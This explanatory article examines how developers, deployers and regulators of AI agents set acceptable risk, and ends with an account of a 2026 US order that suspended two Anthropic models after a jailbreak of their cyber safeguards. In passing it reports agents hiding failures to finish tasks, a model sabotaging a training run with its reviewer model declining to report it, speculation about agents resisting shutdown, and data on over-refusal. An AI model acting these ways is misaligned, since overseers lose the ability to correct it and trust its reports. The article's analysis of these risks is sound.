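# Disagreement over acceptable risk among AI developers, deployers and regulators

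## What acceptable risk means and who has to agree on it

Acceptable risk is the level of risk at which a person or organisation is willing to go ahead without reducing it further. Engineers and safety regulators have worked with the idea for decades. In artificial intelligence, the companies that build systems, the organisations that use them and the public bodies that oversee them disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The disagreement is most pressing for AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software with little supervision. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a payment, but an agent with access to the bank account may send the money before anyone can step in.

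Some of this disagreement is about values. A good deal of it comes from people using the same few words for different things.

### Risk, limit, margin and baseline

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A landlord might let a flat with a gas boiler that fails one night every winter and leaves the tenant cold, or with one that leaks carbon monoxide once in a thousand years. The leak is far less likely, but it is the greater risk because carbon monoxide can kill the tenant.

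If no one takes precautions, the tenant might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying from carbon monoxide, to use invented figures. A yearly inspection lowers that to 1 in 50,000, and adding an alarm lowers it to 1 in 200,000. The last figure is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

A risk limit is a stated level of risk, in words or numbers, above which nobody may build, release or use the system. If the landlord's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, the boiler exceeds it with the inspection alone, but adding the alarm brings the estimated risk down to half the limit. The gap between the estimated risk and the limit is the safety margin, which allows for error in the estimate. A factor of two is a thin margin, because if the true risk is three times the engineer's estimate, the boiler is over the limit without anyone knowing.

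The baseline is the situation against which someone measures added risk. Suppose a new boiler carries a carbon monoxide risk of 1 in 200,000. Compared with an old boiler whose risk was 1 in 20,000, it cuts the risk by nine-tenths. Compared with electric heating, which gives off no carbon monoxide, it adds a risk of 1 in 200,000. Both comparisons are correct, and a landlord and a tenant can each choose the one that suits them. AI companies make such comparisons when they assess "marginal risk", and British law on automated vehicles uses the careful and competent human driver as its baseline.

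### Why the limit comes first

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps of risk management, adapted from International Organization for Standardization standards. An organisation first sets the scope and criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each event would be, compares the results with the criteria, and reduces any risk that exceeds them until it is acceptable.

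The landlord should set the limit on acceptable risk at 1 in 100,000 before the engineer estimates the boiler's risk. A landlord who waits for the estimate can set the limit just above it, so any boiler would pass. A landlord who has already spent money on the boiler is more tempted to do this.

In practice, organisations follow this order less strictly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most capable general-purpose AI systems keep changing, and that an organisation may not know enough at the start to set sensible objectives. Most AI developers also write their criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. They use these thresholds as a stand-in for a limit on harm. The order still matters despite these difficulties, because a limit no longer constrains a system if people change it after seeing that system's results. They can still revise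 the limit for the next system as they learn more.

### The British zones

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published a scheme for judging nuclear risks in 1988 and later extended it to work hazards in general. HSE still relies on it. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three zones:

- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
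- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk to secure a benefit, such as a job or an electricity supply, on condition that the operator assesses it properly, keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and reviews it from time to time.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for more.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) deliberately chose the word "tolerable", which is weaker than "acceptable". Society may be willing to live with a risk that some of the people exposed to it would refuse.

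Case law defines what "reasonably practicable" requires, going back to a coal-mining judgment of 1949. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, explains the test in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. The operator must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Whether the operator can afford the measure does not count. The law sets no ratio for "grossly disproportionate", but John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher.

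In the boiler example, suppose preventing a death is valued at £2 million. The alarm lowers the tenant's yearly risk by 1.5 in 100,000, which is worth £30 a year. An alarm costs less than that, so the landlord must fit it. Electric heating would remove the remaining risk of 1 in 200,000, which is worth £10 a year, but it would cost an extra £400 a year. Because the cost is forty times the benefit, the landlord need not install it. ONR accepts such calculations only as a supplement to reasoned argument. The duty also holds in every zone, so a landlord whose boiler is already in the lowest one must still take a cheap precaution if one is available.

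### Two limits in figures

HSE sets the bottom of the tolerable zone at a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death a year for any one person. It sets the top at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. ONR applies the scheme to radiation accidents. Its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), sets the bounds at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year for any individual, on or off the site. ONR regards a risk above the upper bound as unacceptable, and its inspectors seek no further improvement below the lower bound. ONR explains that these accident targets, which are not legal limits, derive from arguments at public inquiries and from British policy statements on risk.

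The meaning of a risk bound depends on its unit as well as its number. Ziosi and colleagues give the nuclear bounds per plant-year, but ONR states them per person. If 20,000 neighbours each ran a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a plant would kill two of them a year on average without any individual exceeding the bound. For that reason the regulators limit large accidents separately. ONR's draft sets bounds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more.

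American aviation regulation defines acceptable risk in words, and official guidance attaches numbers to them. Under the certification rule for large aircraft, a manufacturer must show that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and cannot result from a single failure. Catastrophic means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of 1 in a billion or less per flight hour, averaged over all aircraft of the type. Less severe failures may be more frequent, up to about 1 in 10 million per hour for "hazardous" ones and 1 in 100,000 for "major" ones. The FAA first assigned such figures in 1982. They are guidelines, and the FAA may still reject a design that meets them, because it also wants engineering judgement behind the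 calculation.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from simple arithmetic on 1970s accident rates. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports about four accidents per million flying hours in that decade, roughly a tenth of which involved aircraft systems. That made four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, and the objective became fewer than one. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, each is allotted a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flying hours.

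The aviation figure therefore limits the risk from one kind of failure, but a passenger is exposed to all hundred kinds. Someone who flies 100 hours a year in aircraft that only just meet the overall objective runs a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 a year from system failures. On HSE's scale that is tolerable, but it is ten times the limit for broadly acceptable risk. Most of the apparent difference in strictness between aviation's 1 in a billion and HSE's 1 in 10,000 comes from what each regulator counts.

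### What people tolerate and what they say they accept

Setting any such number requires a way to find out what level of risk people accept. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, inferred this from behaviour in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a rough balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies, so that accident statistics show the level of risk it accepts. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary benefits of activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electric power. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as hunting, as from those imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly as the cube of the benefit.

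For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much safer or riskier each could acceptably be. The members judged most of the current risk levels too high. They saw little relation between existing risks and benefits, but the risk levels they said they would accept were related to benefits. How familiar a risk was and how much dread it aroused also helped to predict those acceptable levels.

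The two methods give different answers because putting up with a risk is different from approving of it. The tenant may live with the old boiler because rents are high and no other flat is free, or because nobody has mentioned carbon monoxide. Starr's method counts that as acceptance. If asked, the tenant would want a safer boiler, but the tenant gives up nothing by saying so, and the answer may change with the wording of the question. The methods also measure different things, since Starr used recorded deaths and the volunteers used their own impressions of danger. The 76 volunteers, all members of one organisation, are also a narrow sample of the public.

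HSE's experience with gas supports both sides. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is inside the broadly acceptable zone. HSE reports that the public remained concerned, particularly about landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and so put their tenants, often young people, at higher risk than the average. HSE responded with enforcement. The behavioural method has a further weakness for AI agents, which are too new to have the long accident record that Starr used. Any early limit will therefore depend heavily on what people say and on who is asked.

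### The parties to an agent's risk

Suppose the landlord hands the flat to a letting agency, which puts an AI agent in charge of repairs. The agent reads tenants' messages, books engineers and pays their invoices. The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model or built the agent on it. The letting agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or for its customers. A regulator is a public body that can set conditions on, restrict or stop the development, release or use of a system. The tenant and the family upstairs are third parties, exposed to the agent's risk although they did not build it, deploy it or choose to use it.

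The tenant writes to complain of headaches and a dripping tap, and the agent books a plumber for the tap but overlooks the boiler as a possible cause of the headaches. Each party has something different at stake.

The developer earns fees from every customer but risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation if such errors become known. It also sees more of them, because at a million messages a day, a one-in-a-million fault occurs about once a day. The agency saves on wages and can answer tenants at night. It may manage its few hundred flats for years without meeting the fault, so it can overestimate the agent's safety. The regulator earns nothing from the agent's success and is blamed for accidents it might have prevented, which encourages caution, though HSE, for one, also aims to enable innovation. The tenant may get quicker repairs, while the family upstairs gets no benefit from the agent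 and could die from the leak.

Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies such as Microsoft and Google fill several of these roles at once. An AI system can also affect many groups of people. For automated vehicles, one engineering standard lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. Many frameworks recommend consulting such groups, but methods for doing so remain limited.

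Developers, deployers and regulators will never have the same appetite for risk, and they do not need to. They need relative alignment on risk, which means that each knows the others' assumptions about acceptable risk and that these assumptions are close enough to act on. The developer has to disclose which failures it tested for, how often they occurred and under what conditions. The deployer has to describe what the agent will have access to and who could get hurt. The regulator has to state a limit, including its unit, before the results come in. Third parties need someone with the standing to refuse a risk on their behalf.

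If the developer would accept one overlooked message in 10,000 and the agency only one in 20,000, they can settle on the stricter figure. But they may both write "1 in 10,000" into the contract without agreeing on an acceptable risk, because the developer is counting overlooked messages and the agency is counting injured tenants.

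## Why trust in agents and accountability for them depend on an agreed level of risk

Two firms working on the same AI agent can set their risk limits at the same figure but count different things toward it, and months can pass before anyone notices. If the agent then makes an expensive mistake, each firm can show that it kept to its own limit. A customer who lost money still does not know whether it was reasonable to trust the agent or who has to answer for the loss. Settling either question requires a level of acceptable risk that all the parties knew before the mistake.

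### What trust requires

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. The assessment has to come first because every control on an agent can be set more or less strictly. A firm can give its agent five tools or fifty, require human approval above $100 or above $10,000, and check every action or one in a thousand. To choose among these settings, it must know how much residual risk it will accept. A $500 cap on each order limits how much the agent can lose on that order, but someone still has to judge whether $500 is low enough.

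*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) argues that early users will trust agents only if they can see clear boundaries of control and know that people can step in. The operator therefore needs a way to specify risk thresholds and rules for when the agent must hand a decision to a person.

Some sociologists would reject this account of trust. Luhmann (2000) argues in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* that trust is involved only where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought, as when parents leave a child with a new babysitter. Where "the risks remain within acceptable limits", he says, people simply calculate and go ahead. Frederiksen's *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, an interview study of trust between people, found that trust and risk are better described as different ways of managing uncertainty than as parts of one decision.

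People trust one another without estimating anything, often because they have known one another for years. A firm has no such history with a new agent, and the firm is spending other people's money. DeBardeleben's definition is therefore more convincing as a test of when an organisation may reasonably delegate than as a description of what trust feels like.

### What accountability requires

Scholars disagree about accountability even more than about trust. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. It also describes a common core, in which one party owes another an account of its conduct. The first party reports what it did, and the second questions the report. The second party then judges the conduct, which requires some standard, and decides whether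 to impose a sanction.

Cranefield and Oren trace two old traditions of accountability that use different kinds of standards. Estate auditors checked the books against clear rules of accounting. Elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win its confidence, and those who failed could face trial, exile or death. The citizens judging them could disagree about what counted as good conduct.

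Athens shows that people can hold someone to account without a standard fixed beforehand. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whom Cranefield and Oren quote, regards accountability as one of the ways societies produce their norms. But the person being judged cannot know in advance what will satisfy the assembly, and a deployer in that position cannot tell how many checks to build into an agent. After a loss, the deployer will argue for a lenient standard and the customer for a strict one, because each can see which would help their case. Open argument is a good way to choose a limit, but an assembly cannot debate each of the thousands of decisions an agent makes in a month, so routine supervision has to work more like an audit.

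### One agent, three limits

In an invented example, a household shopping service buys an AI agent from a developer and lets it order goods for customers. The agent makes 50,000 purchases a month and gets 100 of them (0.2%) wrong. Sellers refund 90 of those, and the other ten customers lose $150 each, or $1,500 in total.

| Party | Limit | Result | Verdict | Unrecovered losses the limit would allow each month |
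|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | At least 99.5% of purchases correct | 99.8% | Pass | 25 |
| Deployer | At most $5,000 of losses a month | $1,500 | Pass | 33 |
| Regulator | At most 1 unrecovered loss per 10,000 purchases | 2 per 10,000 | Fail | 5 |

The three limits cannot be compared directly as the parties wrote them, so the last column converts them into one unit. The conversion assumes that sellers keep refunding nine in ten errors and that each remaining loss is $150. The developer's limit, for instance, permits 250 wrong purchases, of which 25 would go unrefunded. On this measure, the regulator's limit is five times as strict as the developer's and more than six times as strict as the deployer's.

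The conversion fails when conditions change. If sellers refund only half of the errors, 50 customers lose a total of $7,500 and the agent exceeds the deployer's limit, but the developer's score stays at 99.8%. If one of the ten customers loses $3,000 and the other nine lose $150 each, the total is $4,350 and the agent stays within the deployer's limit. The regulator's count doesn't change either, because a $3,000 loss counts the same as a $150 one.

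One of the ten customers now asks who is responsible for the missing $150. The developer says the agent did better than the contract required, and the deployer says losses are well within budget. If the regulator published its limit before the month began and said it bound the deployer, the customer can hold the deployer to account. If the regulator announces the limit afterwards, the deployer can fairly object that it had no chance to comply.

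Even when everyone accepts a limit, the parties still have to decide who will meet it and who pays for the losses it permits. To meet the regulator's figure, the developer could halve the error rate to 0.1%, or the deployer could recover the money for 95 wrong purchases in 100 instead of 90. Each firm would rather the other did it. In a month with exactly five losses, the agent would pass all three tests, but five customers would still be $150 short.

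### Accountability asymmetry

If a human buyer had placed those orders, the shopping service could warn or dismiss the buyer. Knowing this beforehand makes most buyers more careful. After an agent's mistake, the service can restrict the agent's tools or switch it off, and the developer can retrain the model. But the agent that chose the action has no job or reputation to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. The argument does not depend on people being more reliable than machines or on whether AI systems are conscious.

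DeBardeleben's main example is an agent that must rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reveals the fault, but either step would hide a scientific problem. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that they may personally face consequences for it. An agent with better foresight might predict the hidden damage and still take the shortcut if its objective rewards completion strongly enough.

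As Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding*, a colleague who signs off on a change can face questions and sanctions later. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. Colleagues also say when they are unsure, whereas current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds, so a supervisor can't easily tell from their tone when to doubt them.

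DeBardeleben warns that if developers tried to discipline agents by giving them something to lose, an agent with a strong interest in its own survival could resist shutdown or conceal its defects. He would instead build discipline into the deployment through narrow permissions, reversible actions, complete logs and a reviewer separate from the process that proposes an action. A second AI model may not be separate enough to be that reviewer. In simulated tests by the AI company Anthropic, one model sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the model reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

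These controls make it more important to state an explicit level of risk for agents than for human staff. An experienced buyer can work from a rough sense of what would get them fired. A rule that sends large orders to a person for approval needs a dollar threshold, and whoever sets it is deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if they don't realize it. DeBardeleben offers reasoning and a checklist of controls but doesn't measure how much the controls reduce losses.

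### Agents with their own attitude to risk

A limit on average losses also doesn't restrict how much an agent's losses can vary. One shopping agent might lose $1,500 every month in small amounts, while another loses nothing for eleven months and then $18,000 in the twelfth. Both have the same average monthly loss over the year, but many customers would accept only the first.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, examine such differences for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, with funding from OpenAI. They start from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up:

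EU(A) = Σ u(A|Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ)

Here u is the value of taking action A if the world is in state Sᵢ, and p is the probability of that state. A coin flip that pays 10 or costs 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does one that pays 1,000,010 or costs 1,000,001. Someone who cares only about expected utility is indifferent between them, but most people would refuse the second. In one well-known set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes.

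An agent that acts for someone therefore needs an attitude to risk as well as a list of preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two broad designs. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a good personal assistant would. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer fixes or tightly constrains the attitude, and users choose among tools after seeing their track records.

AI agents may have attitudes to risk that nobody chose. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six language models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. Participants rated the danger before choosing an action, so the researchers could distinguish misjudging a risk from knowingly taking it. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three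 tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

The models' attitudes to risk also covered a narrower range than people's, so a deployer that picks a model may be picking an attitude that suits some customers badly. Three simulations are limited evidence for that conclusion, and developers have since replaced several of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

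### Sharing responsibility

A mismatch in attitudes to risk also affects who is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous system can leave a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible for an outcome. He reasoned that neither the developer nor the user controls what the system does, and that it makes no sense to blame the system itself.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think that many such gaps are only apparent. They follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compares an agent and its supervisor to a child and an adult robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and could step in at any moment, so the adult bears most of the blame. Similarly, developers who design, monitor and update an agent, and users who supervise it, share responsibility for its actions. But a user may not be responsible when the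 agent takes risks the user would never have taken, in which case the developer bears more of the responsibility.

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little power to prevent the harm. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. American investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver being distracted by her phone, but also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that the driver said she believed was on, and the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that she may have been legally liable without having had enough support to be fairly held morally responsible.

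They recommend that developers publish track records, say how they divide responsibility and restrict the attitudes to risk that an agent can adopt. On their account, a developer is reckless if it knowingly exposes people to unjustified risk. They argue that no general rule can determine how much risk is unacceptable, because that depends on the stakes and the setting. Even when responsibility is shared, therefore, somebody must still set an acceptable level of risk for each use.

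### Whether liability and insurance would be enough

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If the shopping service had to repay all ten customers, they would get their money back without anyone agreeing on an acceptable number of losses. The service would also have a reason to prevent losses. If an extra check cost $800 a month and prevented eight of the ten losses, it would save $1,200 in repayments, so the service would buy it. An insurer could cover the occasional month with unusually high losses.

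This objection is largely right for small losses that customers can trace. It is weaker where money cannot repair the harm, as when a tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning, or where the damages exceed the firm's assets. It also depends on customers making claims. If only four of the ten customers pursue their $150, the service loses $600 a month and the check saves it just $480, so the service does not buy the check, even though it would have spared customers $1,200 of losses. An insurer does not remove the need for a level of risk either, because it must decide what rate of loss to cover and on what conditions.

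DeBardeleben accepts that the organisation should be liable, and says his own argument depends on it. He replies that liability affects the agent only through the deployer's choices, so the deployer must turn it into controls before the agent acts. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* that accountability mechanisms take effect only after something has happened.

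In a Canadian case described by Clatterbuck and colleagues, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal found that the airline had not taken "reasonable care" to make the chatbot accurate, and held it to the promise. That finding was enough to decide one refund, but it did not establish how many wrong answers in 10,000 would count as reasonable care for other airlines. A tribunal can award compensation without an agreed level of risk, but it is much harder to decide without one whether a firm was at fault or whether its agent should keep running.

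### Limits that a regulator imposes

A regulator can also set a limit without asking whether developers and deployers agree. Safety regulators do this routinely, so accountability cannot depend on consensus.

Accountability does depend on the firms being able to apply the limit. In the shopping example, the developer records wrong purchases and the deployer records dollars lost. The regulator limits unrecovered losses per 10,000 purchases, which neither firm counts, so both could break the rule without knowing it. They can comply even if they think the limit is too strict, provided they understand its unit and share their records. This is the relative alignment on risk described earlier.

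A limit that firms regard as arbitrary is easier to evade. For example, a shopping service could give a customer who lost $150 a $10 voucher and record the loss as recovered. The regulator could close that loophole by defining "recovered", but it would need to know how refunds work, and the deployer knows that best. A limit works better if the regulator first consults the people who will have to measure compliance with it.

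### When people may reasonably differ

Some differences in risk tolerance don't need to be resolved. One customer may want to approve every order above $20, while another may be happy to let the agent spend $500. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to choosing a pension investment. They reproduce a table of hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014 from the broker Charles Schwab, in which a conservative portfolio earned 8.1% a year and lost 14.0% at worst, while an aggressive one earned 10.0% a year and lost 44.4% at worst.

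Two investors can read that table and reasonably choose differently because it shows the same measures over the same period for both portfolios. The broker also limits the range by offering no portfolio made up entirely of stocks or entirely of bonds. Customers of shopping agents would similarly need comparable records of errors and losses, and a limit on how much risk any agent may take when spending.

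The developer must also choose a default risk setting for customers who express no preference. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for assuming the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She gives the example of a driver whose rear seatbelts are broken, who needs the passengers' permission to drive without repairing them, but not to repair them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule gives too little weight to missed gains. An overcautious financial agent, for example, may miss returns that its client would gladly have taken a risk to pursue. A developer that chooses a default therefore applies its own attitude to risk, and customers can judge that choice only if they know what it is.

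This freedom also stops where other people bear the risk. A passenger may be willing to travel 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, but pedestrians have not agreed to that risk.

### People who never chose the risk

For those pedestrians, "trust" may be the wrong word. Luhmann distinguishes risk, which comes from a person's own decision, from danger, which comes from outside. People who take a risk can trust someone and later regret it, while people who face a danger can at most have confidence that it will not reach them. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. A firm that uses an AI system takes a risk, but the people affected by its decisions face a danger, so on Luhmann's view it is meaningless to expect them to trust the system.

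People may even have good reason to distrust an AI system. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses one to predict illness and set premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, the insurer still earns more if the system overestimates a customer's risk.

A danger can become a risk when the people exposed to it are given a choice. A customer who joined the shopping service when staff placed the orders faces a danger if nobody has told them that an agent now does it. If the service explains the change and lets customers keep a human buyer, those who choose the agent take a risk and can be said to trust it. The family living above a faulty boiler has no such choice when the letting agency hands repairs to an agent.

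Luhmann's distinction therefore limits the argument about trust to people who can decide whether to use an agent, but it strengthens the argument about accountability. A customer who dislikes the agent's record can leave, while the family upstairs depends entirely on the risk limit and on whoever must answer for exceeding it. Because the family cannot refuse the risk, there is a case for setting them a stricter limit, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does for members of the public.

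## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest models of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic, which had released the models three days earlier, switched them off for everyone that night. The US government had never before limited the release of a leading AI model, and it had not published a maximum acceptable level of risk for such models. Officials acted because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic knew of the finding and considered it minor.

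### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had launched the first Mythos model in April and judged it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5 to a small number of these partners, but released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards to restrict its hacking abilities. The most important safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

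Within two days, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon is a Glasswing partner, offers Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Fortune's *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

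Accounts of what officials then asked of Anthropic conflict. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives his version at length. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Sources close to the company deny that it ever refused a fix. The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same work, which officials waiting for a fix could have taken as a refusal.

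Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner access inside the United States also counts as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for all users. A US official later said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Amodei called Lutnick to say the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

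Officials also objected to the way Anthropic had released Fable 5. On 2 June, a week before the release, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security that created an interagency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. According to sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), the government had described Fable 5 to Anthropic as the order's first test case. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic failed to "honor" the order and released a model it knew someone could jailbreak. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release.

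According to Developments Today's *Government Pressure Meets the Limits of Model Security*, which relies on other outlets' reporting, officials objected because they wanted Anthropic to wait until the clearinghouse had reviewed the model, but the government had not finished setting up the review. If so, Anthropic could have satisfied them only by postponing the release indefinitely.

### The repair and what it cost users

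Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June. Working with the government and Amazon, they trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026) for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

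Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and what gets through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch repeated attempts, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose.

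The extra protection inconveniences users because the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic gives no figure. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Outside testers had already measured refusals under Fable 5's original safeguards. The model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. These figures reflect all the safeguards together, so they are a poor measure of the cybersecurity safeguards' effect. They do suggest that falling back to Opus 4.8 makes up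 for most of the loss from refusals on questions the older model can handle.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic maintains that Amazon's jailbreak got past the blocks on requests within this margin, but not on the dangerous requests beyond it.

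Reports differ on what government testers thought of the safeguards. Anthropic said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company go further. Testers could hold both opinions, since safeguards can be the strongest in the industry and still be too weak for the model they are meant to control. Neither account includes the testers' results.

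### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic had warned at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that no developer could meet this demand. The government eventually lifted its controls after a repair that does not stop all attempts, even those that use a known technique. By then both sides accepted some risk, but they still disagreed about how much risk this jailbreak had shown.

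The main evidence on Anthropic's side is a test it ran itself. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, had already described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known.

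Many outside specialists took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on an international agreement on exports of sensitive technology, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her. She said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the model did ordinary defensive work that security teams need every day. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

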